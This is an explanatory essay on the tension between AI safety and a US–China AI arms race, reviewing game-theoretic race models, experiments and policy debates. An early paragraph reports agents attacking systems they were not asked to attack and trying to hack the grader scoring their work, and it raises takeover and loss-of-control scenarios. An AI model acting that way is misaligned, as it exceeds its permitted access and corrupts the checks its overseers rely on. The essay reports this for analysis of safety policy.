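# Whether AI safety can advance without escalating an AI arms race

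## The two aims and why they may conflict

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. An AI arms race, loosely defined, is a competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to have the most powerful AI first. Researchers, officials and company heads often call for more safety and less racing together. One policy can sometimes achieve both, but the two aims can also conflict. If a government slows its own laboratories to make their systems safer, a rival may take the lead. Rushing to stay ahead may lead it to deploy systems that nobody has tested properly. Successful safety research can also intensify the competition, because an army will use a machine more freely once it trusts it. People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree sharply about which of these effects is the largest.

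### Safety and capability

Capability is what an AI system can do, such as write software, find flaws in a computer network, or plan an experiment. Safety concerns the harm those abilities can cause. A system may pursue goals its developers never intended and resist correction, which researchers call loss of control. It may help a user who wants to make a biological weapon, which is misuse. Or it may fail in conditions its testers did not foresee. Safety work addresses all three through training methods that shape a model's behaviour, tools for examining its internal workings, safeguards against dangerous requests, and extensive testing. A system is "aligned" when it pursues what its developers and users want from it.

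An incident in 2026 shows why the distinction matters. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was slight, but he worries that a swarm no worse aligned but more capable could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet. The same fault would do far more harm, so safety work that is enough today will not be enough for a stronger model.

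Safety and usefulness overlap. For example, a model that follows instructions faithfully is both safer and more useful. Some of the problems discussed below arise from this overlap.

### Three contests with one name

In an AI race, each side speeds up its AI work because it expects to lose something if a rival reaches the goal first. At least three contests fit that description, and they differ in who competes and what the winner gains.

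Companies race for customers and capital. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) describes a handful of barely regulated firms chasing market share and investors' money, and he expects the worst. Amodei, whose firm Karpf considers the current winner, concedes that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Armed forces are racing to adopt AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (now called the Department of War), told his staff to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He also ordered monthly progress reports that measure speed of deployment. Armed forces get these models largely from private firms, so militaries differ here in how fast they can absorb technology that others invented.

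The third contest is for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, sets out the reasoning. Developers first reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human experts across a wide range of mental work. Such a system could then improve its own design, and the improved version could do so again. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Progress might then become so fast that whoever started it either gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, or lost control of the system. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement has been under way across the industry since roughly the summer of 2026. President Trump now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a name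 for AI in general, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026), but most other writers keep the older, narrower meaning.

The contests overlap, since a single company may use the same model to sell to consumers, supply an army and pursue superintelligence. But their remedies differ. A law that bound every American laboratory equally would ease the pressure between those laboratories but not between Washington and Beijing.

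### The security dilemma and escalation

Rivals can end up in an arms race even when each wants only to be safe from the other. In the standard account of this "security dilemma", the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that many of the steps a state takes to make itself more secure make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Paul Scharre, 2021) gives an example from the First World War, when Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much. Scharre expects AI to produce a similar trap over speed, in which each army hands more decisions to machines because the other might, until commanders on both sides have less control over the fighting than they would like.

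Escalation is a step by one rival that raises the stakes or the risk of conflict and prompts the other to respond. These steps can start small. CFG's *The Geopolitics of AGI* lists export controls, cyberattacks and deterrence among the ways governments might try to hold back a competitor. Escalation can also be unintended. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, one government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). In that case the two aims coincide, because reducing the risk of such an accident also reduces the risk of war.

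### Four links between the aims

They do not always coincide, and the arguments over AI policy rest on four claims about how safety and racing affect each other.

One claim is that racing leads developers to neglect safety. Scharre's evidence comes from older weapons. The programme that built the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, was under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers. The skipped tests would have revealed the risk, which nobody had deliberately accepted. Hegseth goes further and accepts the risk openly, ranking the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment" in his memorandum.

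A less familiar claim is that advances in safety speed up the race. Scharre recommends more rigorous testing partly because it makes military AI more effective as well as safer. That gives militaries a good reason to fund the testing, but their rivals also have reason to worry if reliable weapons are fielded sooner and in greater numbers. Amodei (2026) raises a related concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He founded Anthropic on the idea that a careful company could get its competitors to adopt better practices. He says a company has the most influence when it is in the lead, but a leading company also accelerates the whole field.

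Others hold that a secure lead gives a developer time for safety work, because only a developer well ahead of its rivals can stop to test and repair without losing its place. Amodei applies this argument to countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that the democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones.

The last claim is that restraint gives safety researchers more time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Current models do show these faults, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

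AsiaOne collected estimates of the American lead over China that range from three to eight months, and some in the industry think the lead is shrinking. Even if the United States spent its whole lead on safety, it would not get the year or two that Amodei wants unless China also slowed down.

### Keeping the lead, or slowing down first

Some people, including Amodei, want to keep the American lead in AI and use it for safety. They believe that someone will build very powerful AI and that it must not be an authoritarian state. They therefore want to deny China advanced chips, keep American companies ahead, and use the lead for what Amodei calls pacing, which means limiting the rate of capability gains without stopping development. This plan doesn't require trusting Beijing, but its reliance on a lead is a weakness. Bauschard asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country may have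 the better model and the other the better factories. He also warns that an overwhelming American advantage might give China a reason to act before it is too late. A lead can also be hard to keep. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Knowing that such a model could be built was enough to direct DeepSeek's effort.

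Advocates of slowing down by agreement first reply that such a race defeats its own purpose. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It follows that a rival about to lose would have every reason to fight, and that the winner might lose control of what it had built. They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above two thirds. If racing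 alone is instead worth 4 and joint restraint 3, racing is better whatever the value of p, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The case for agreement therefore requires that leaders fear an uncontrolled superintelligence more than they want a sole lead, and that each has good grounds for believing the other is holding back. Some advocates want much more than a slowdown. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

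### Whether "arms race" is the right description

Other writers think both camps wrongly assume that there is an AI arms race. Scharre's objection in 2021 rested partly on the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at once, driven by the rivalry itself. Ordinary growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. The US military spent about $5 billion on AI in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition". He also observes that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon.

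This is a sound point about terminology, but it does little to show how serious the danger is. Scharre does not claim otherwise, and most of his article is about the security dilemma and the temptation to skip tests. Wallace's measure is also poorly suited to AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, on a narrower count than the $5 billion figure. That is growth of about 31 percent a year, but it barely changes a total military budget of more than $700 billion. Most AI investment is private and does not appear in military budgets at all.

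Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, objects to the story of a race more than to the label. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, warned that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. By 2025 he and Kristy Loke were arguing in The Wire China that China was not racing towards AGI at all. They said that American companies were, and that these companies used the threat of a Chinese AGI to fend off regulation. The Transformer article, which draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, adds that China's main national blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise compute, the computing power that a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. Opponents of a California bill that would have required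 safety tests told voters that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

On this view, talk of an AI race is harmful because it creates one. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a manufactured security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's new investment as further proof that the race is real. There is a little direct testimony about the effect in China. After the US government published its AI Action Plan in 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

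Leaders in Washington now describe AI as a contest. The Action Plan opens with the race, Hegseth's memorandum uses the words "AI arms race", and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, has said that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, considers the phrase "arms race" apt because AI is reordering the sources of military power. There is less evidence that leaders in Beijing describe AI this way. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and AsiaOne reports that both capitals regard AI as critical to their economic and military competitiveness, a subject important enough for Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss in September 2026. None of this amounts to a race to build superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development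 paths" for general AI.

So the reply succeeds against anyone who denies that there is any race. A race requires only the expectation of loss, and Washington has that expectation and acts on it, regardless of who first created it. The reply is much weaker against Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about AGI, although his fullest case for that claim dates from 2025, before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei, and Chinese policy may have changed since. American laboratories can slow down by about as much as their lead of a few months allows if Beijing is pursuing superintelligence, and by more if it mainly wants factories and exports.

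## How competition reduces spending on safety

The skipped tests on the Osprey show that schedule pressure can lead to deaths. But one aircraft programme can't show how much safety competitors will give up, or what would persuade them to give up less. Many researchers have used game theory to study these questions. In their models, developers understand the danger and would suffer from a disaster themselves, but they cut safety anyway because a rival might win.

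### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work extends or disputes. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

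Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can outscore it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stays out as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

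The leader takes as much safety as this allows, so s = min(1, Δ/e), the same result as in the paper. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the same lead and e = 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent. In the second case, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just below 0.3 to win, which would be worth just below 0.3 to it. Standing aside is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the laggard gains nothing by undercutting the leader.

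The laggard never wins this race, but its willingness to cut corners still reduces safety. The formula also bears on the argument between those who want to keep a lead and those who want an agreement first to reduce enmity. Enmity is the numerator of the fraction and the lead is the denominator, so halving the enmity improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead. However, a lead measured in months can't be converted into a value of Δ, because nobody knows how many months a given precaution would delay progress.

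### More teams and more information

To study races with more teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains little. They then compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster.

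| Ceiling and enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every row here. When capabilities are public, this is because only the gap between the top two teams matters, and that gap shrinks as teams are added. With n teams it averages µ/(n + 1), which is a third of µ for two teams and a sixth for five. However, if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

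The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would decide the outcome. Compared with each team knowing only its own position, the table shows that making everything public leaves two teams worse off when enmity is high but better off when it is lower. The body of the paper acknowledges this, but the abstract overstates the result by saying that danger rises the more teams know about themselves and each other.

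Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace much of this to another assumption, that the higher score always wins. In their version luck matters too. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 88 percent at m = 20, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the original one.

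More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States that learn of each other's progress may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or find that they are close and cut it sharply. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier paper that complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own strength.

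Whether AI laboratories should publish their progress depends partly on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and the route is clear. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the route was much clearer. American spending then climbed to 0.4 percent of national output, and the first test went ahead although Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Frontier AI looks closer to the bomb project in 1942, because each model builds on the last. If the AI race is highly decisive and leads are small, openness about capabilities could make a one-off race worse.

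The historical cases offer weaker support than the mathematics. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the US Air Force believed them. The United States raced, and in 1961 found that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The paper treats this as a case of a state that thought it was behind, could not see its rival's true position, and took risks. The launch of Sputnik, a public sign that the contest was close, also led Washington to speed up its satellite programme. Both cases fit the model, but they provide much more evidence of how hard states raced than of how much safety they gave up.

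### How unsafe development spreads

These models assume that racers calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well. In its simulations, 100 developers meet in pairs and race over many rounds towards a large prize. Careful developers pay for safety in every round. Careless ones don't, and they move v times as fast, but if they are careless throughout, they lose all their winnings with probability p. A third type starts out careful and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous round. Developers compare earnings and tend to adopt the more successful strategy, so the strategies that earn most spread.

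When the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, two thresholds determine the outcome. The first is the level of risk above which developers do better as a group by being careful. Two careless developers share the prize just as two careful ones do, but they get it v times as fast, and each loses its share with probability p. Care is therefore better for the group when v(1 − p) is below 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/v.

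The condition for care to spread by imitation is stricter, because a careless developer wins the whole prize when it meets a careful one. Against an opponent equally likely to be careful or careless, a careful developer gets a quarter of the prize on average, while a careless one gets three quarters, multiplied by v(1 − p). Care therefore spreads only if 3v(1 − p) is below 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that developers are careful anyway, and regulation changes little. Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, carelessness also spreads, but it raises the group's average earnings, so a rule against it would lower them. With more than two teams, the middle range grows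 and the top range, where developers are careful without regulation, disappears.

When the prize is distant, earnings in each round matter more than the final prize, and careful developers prosper. Where the risk is small, they can be more careful than is good for their own earnings, and strict monitoring makes this worse. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier version of the work, add that developers who copy their opponents help to sustain safety in a long race, especially when monitoring is weak, but that the copying comes too late in a short race. They infer that announcing the imminent arrival of human-level AI could itself reduce precautions, which is close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about talk of a race.

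The finding that regulation can do harm depends on measuring social welfare as the developers' average payoff. By that measure, carelessness that carries a 30 percent chance of losing everything counts as beneficial innovation. That may be a fair description of a start-up risking its investors' money, but not of a disaster that would strike people who never entered the race. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that hit the other racers, and their thresholds held in the short race. Unlike bystanders, though, those racers can expect a share of the prize. Counting bystanders' losses makes regulation worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33 percent.

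### What people do in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race of this kind with people. They recruited participants online, paired them up, and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units but risked losing all their earnings. The probability of that loss rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The player who finished behind kept their smaller earnings without this risk.

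Both preregistered predictions failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The first failure is a problem for the evolutionary model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the main reference setting, the model predicts a drop in unsafe choices from 98 percent to 2 percent between those two levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han can fit the model to the data only by making imitation weak and adding a lot of random behaviour. The sharp thresholds may hold for an idealised population, but individual people seem to shift between unsafe and safe choices much more gradually.

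The opponent's conduct did correlate with unsafe choices. When a player was level with its opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 percent. This result is consistent with *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues on other grounds that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

The evidence for the effect in the experiment's title, falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the player who was ahead tended to play more safely, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimate changed sign. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that all of these patterns come from analyses they chose after the main tests had failed.

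The experiment also gave every participant a rival, so it cannot show how much competition itself reduces safety. One player's disaster did not hurt the other, although such shared harm is the central feature of the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu.

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect. This does not count against the prediction that more teams mean more danger, because some of the models may not have followed the game. When Pham and colleagues examined one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

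### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of the effect. In Gan's model, three laboratories decide how much of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would ruin all three. Each laboratory has reason to go faster than the three would jointly choose, because arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize and because it counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for everyone.

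In the main scenario, racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of that difference, and danger the laboratories don't take into account explains the rest. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, competition's share is 44 percent.

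These numbers should not be read as estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The contest therefore looks important in part because its strength was chosen to match the speed assumed at the start. The common rule would also require a drastic cut in research. By the model's formula, stretching the takeoff to 69 months means cutting capability research from half of a laboratory's compute to less than 0.1 percent, because compute keeps growing in the meantime.

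The paper is still useful for comparing a rule about safety budgets with a rule about speed. In its model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, five times the starting level, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. A rule about speed would lower it far more.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Gan likewise finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. Including Armstrong's and Han's, four models built in quite different ways now find that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. This is probably the best-supported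 theoretical result about AI races, though it still lacks a good experimental test.

### Dropping the assumptions

Most of these results depend on simplifications, and three of them matter a great deal for policy.

In the original model, the race ends with one winner, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), in which self-interest can lead two countries to a moratorium, makes the same assumption and lists it as one to relax. In practice, laggards release their systems too. In the worked example with e = 0.5, the leader chose safety of 0.6, and a formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues gives 0.3 as the laggard's best choice. If both systems go into use and count equally, average safety is 0.45 and the chance of disaster is 55 percent, compared with 40 percent when only the leader's system counts.

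That calculation holds the two choices fixed, but in practice they would get worse, because each side now bears the full burden of its own precautions while sharing the benefit with its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when neither side knows its capability and each contributes half of overall safety, safety at an enmity of 0.9 falls to 55 percent of its former level, provided it started below the maximum. Without a single winner, then, the claim that competition reduces safety is stronger, but the claim that a lead improves safety is weaker, because the leader's caution does nothing about what the laggard releases.

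A second simplification is that each side chooses once and then faces one possible disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, in a race with no finishing line. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, both firms run a continuing risk of losing all future profits. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome within the main class of strategies studied is that both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

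The paper gives a condition under which both firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together. If racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year, and safety research advances at half that speed, the condition is met once racing carries an effective hazard of 2 percent a year. Meeting it does not guarantee restraint, since each firm must also resist the temptation to pull ahead. But it shows that purely selfish firms can hold back at risks far below those in the earlier models, provided they can observe and respond to each other.

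So competitors do not have to race when they face repeated choices, and the advice about secrecy no longer holds either. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Knowing a rival's position can prompt a firm to speed up in a single, highly decisive race, but it makes restraint possible in a long one. Laboratories that release a new model every few months are closer to the long race, which favours openness, unless one of them believes that the next model will decide the race permanently.

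Slower development is also not necessarily safer if the danger is spread over time. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping a powerful one in use. Delay helps when safety researchers use the extra months well. If they made no progress in that time, and all the danger came from systems already running, delay would only prolong exposure to it.

The third simplification is that each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. If it instead lowers performance by k units, the score is c − ks, and the same steps as before give a leader's safety of min(1, Δ/(ke)). With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.3 to 0.6, and at k = 0.3 the leader is completely safe. If k is zero or negative, because the precaution leaves performance unchanged or improves it, even a team with no lead has no reason to skip it. The race to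 the bottom therefore applies only to precautions that slow a developer down. Holding a finished model back for three months of testing clearly does, but training a model to follow instructions faithfully may not.

That algebra treats enmity as fixed, but safety work might change it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal players who learn about safety at the same given rate. Its preliminary analysis of players who choose how much to invest points to a "Saviour's Trap", in which a player that has invested more in safety than its rival has an extra reason to win the race. In the original model's terms, that player's enmity, e, has increased. A laboratory that trusts only its own precautions may therefore be more careful than its rivals but also less willing to let them win.

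## When safer technology leads to more risk-taking

A laboratory that makes its systems safer has less reason to limit how it uses them. It may deploy them more widely or release the next model sooner, and its rivals may do the same once they learn the method. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a technology has become safer, which cancels some or all of the safety gain.

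Suppose each unit of AI that a company deploys carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, and the company deploys 5 units. The total risk is about 10 percent. Researchers then halve the risk per unit to 1 percent. If the company stays at 5 units, the total falls to 5 percent. If it expands to 8 units, the total is 8 percent, so the expansion cancels three fifths of the reduction. At 12 units the total is 12 percent, which is higher than before the researchers' advance.

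A company that fears disaster might still expand that far, or much further. Imagine that it already has 40 to lose, that each unit adds 1 to its value, and that a disaster wipes out everything. With n units at a risk of q each, its expected value is

(40 + n)(1 − qn).

When q is 2 percent, the company's expected value is highest at 5 units, where the total risk is 10 percent, as in the example. When q is 1 percent, it is highest at 30 units, where the total risk is 30 percent. The company benefits from taking the greater risk, since its expected value rises from 40.5 to 49. But people outside the company are worse off, because they share the disaster and not the profits.

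### What limits the offset

That extreme result assumes that the advance halves the risk however many units the company deploys, and that the thirtieth unit is worth as much as the first. If the advance halves the risk of only the first five units, the company expands to about 6 units and the total risk falls to 7.5 percent. If nobody has a use for more than 8 units, the company stops at 8 and does not deploy more when safety improves later, so the improvement lowers the total risk in full.

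Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe added competition between developers to the problem in their safety-performance trade-off model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, explains it with a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company can keep the same performance and be safer, or trade some of the added safety for more performance. Competition favours the second choice because performance wins customers. In some cases, companies trade away all the added safety, and the systems they deploy are as risky as before, even though every company knows the safer method.

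The breakthrough clearly helps when companies are already at a "performance boundary", where more performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't readily trade the extra safety for performance, so they keep it. Oddly, this means safety research is most reliably useful when developers are careless, because careless developers are already at the boundary. Developers who hold back out of caution might respond to a small advance by holding back less, so only large improvements are sure to help with them.

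Modeling Cooperation thinks safety research is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice. In its model, total risk ends up higher than it started only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group calls these assumptions "quite restrictive." The first is the same assumption that took the imaginary company to 30 units.

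### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing for a technology such as a new AI weapon. A reversal is much easier to produce in this model. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up each period. In each period it can wait or deploy, and if it deploys, it chooses how capable a version to use. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at level 3 can win without any risk. Losing reduces a state's utility by e, which represents the enmity between the two, and a disaster reduces it by 1. Since e is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

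Unlike the teams in Armstrong's basic race model, these states have a reason to wait, because they may learn how to deploy safely. A safety advance can weaken that reason. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk a state runs each time it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and find that behaviour changes at about 20 percent and again at about 17 percent. Solving the model with their parameter values gives these chances of the race ending in disaster.

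| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker, safer version | 4% |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy their most powerful version | 9% to 10% |
| Just under 17% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 18% |
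| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

As the risk per deployment falls from above 20 percent to just under 17 percent, the danger of the race more than quadruples. Below that point, further safety advances reduce the total danger because the states are already using the most powerful version they have. Even at 5 percent, the lowest risk possible in the example, the race is slightly more dangerous than when the technology was too risky for anyone to use at full power. Where several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so these figures describe the best case.

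A safety advance is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals, because they are already using little caution. If researchers cut the risk per deployment from 25 to 15 percent, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.3 rises from 4 to 16 percent, because the states had been holding back and now stop. At an enmity of 0.6, it falls from 27 to 16 percent, because both states were already deploying at full power. Lower enmity is still better before the advance and no worse after it.

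These results look much more pessimistic than Modeling Cooperation's, although three of the same researchers worked on both models. The difference probably comes partly from the choices each model allows. Stafford's states pick from a handful of versions, so a small improvement can move a state straight from a weak version to a powerful one. Developers who can adjust performance gradually would more often give up only part of the safety gain. Some real decisions are gradual, such as how much a company widens access to a model, and others are all-or-nothing, such as whether a government lets a weapon fire without human approval.

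The paper also examines when a state that has fallen behind will gamble. Start with two states that are level with each other and could each deploy a cautious version. One attempt causes a disaster with probability d and ends the race, one way or the other, with probability p. Waiting gives each state an even chance of losing, which costs it e/2 on average. A state that makes one attempt pays d in expected disaster and escapes the cost of waiting with probability p. Both therefore wait as long as

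pe/2 ≤ d, or pe ≤ 2d,

which is the paper's condition for a race without any risk. If d is 1 percent and p is 10 percent, both wait until one has a perfectly safe version, provided that enmity is no more than 0.2.

With somewhat more enmity, two equally advanced states deploy the cautious version, but a laggard still waits because it understands the technology less well, so the same performance would carry a higher risk. The world is then safer while one state is behind. When enmity is high and the laggard's inferior version has a fair chance of winning, the laggard deploys it anyway. Catching up would then reduce the shared risk, because the laggard could get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level has too much to lose by cheating, but one who is slightly behind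 may decide that a short cut is the only way to win.

This is a problem for those who want to keep a lead and use it for safety. In the basic race model, a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. In this model, a moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival can be the most dangerous position, and an American lead of three to eight months may be such a lead. The paper considers whether outside countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull further ahead. It then warns against reading the result so broadly, and suggests that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy may work better.

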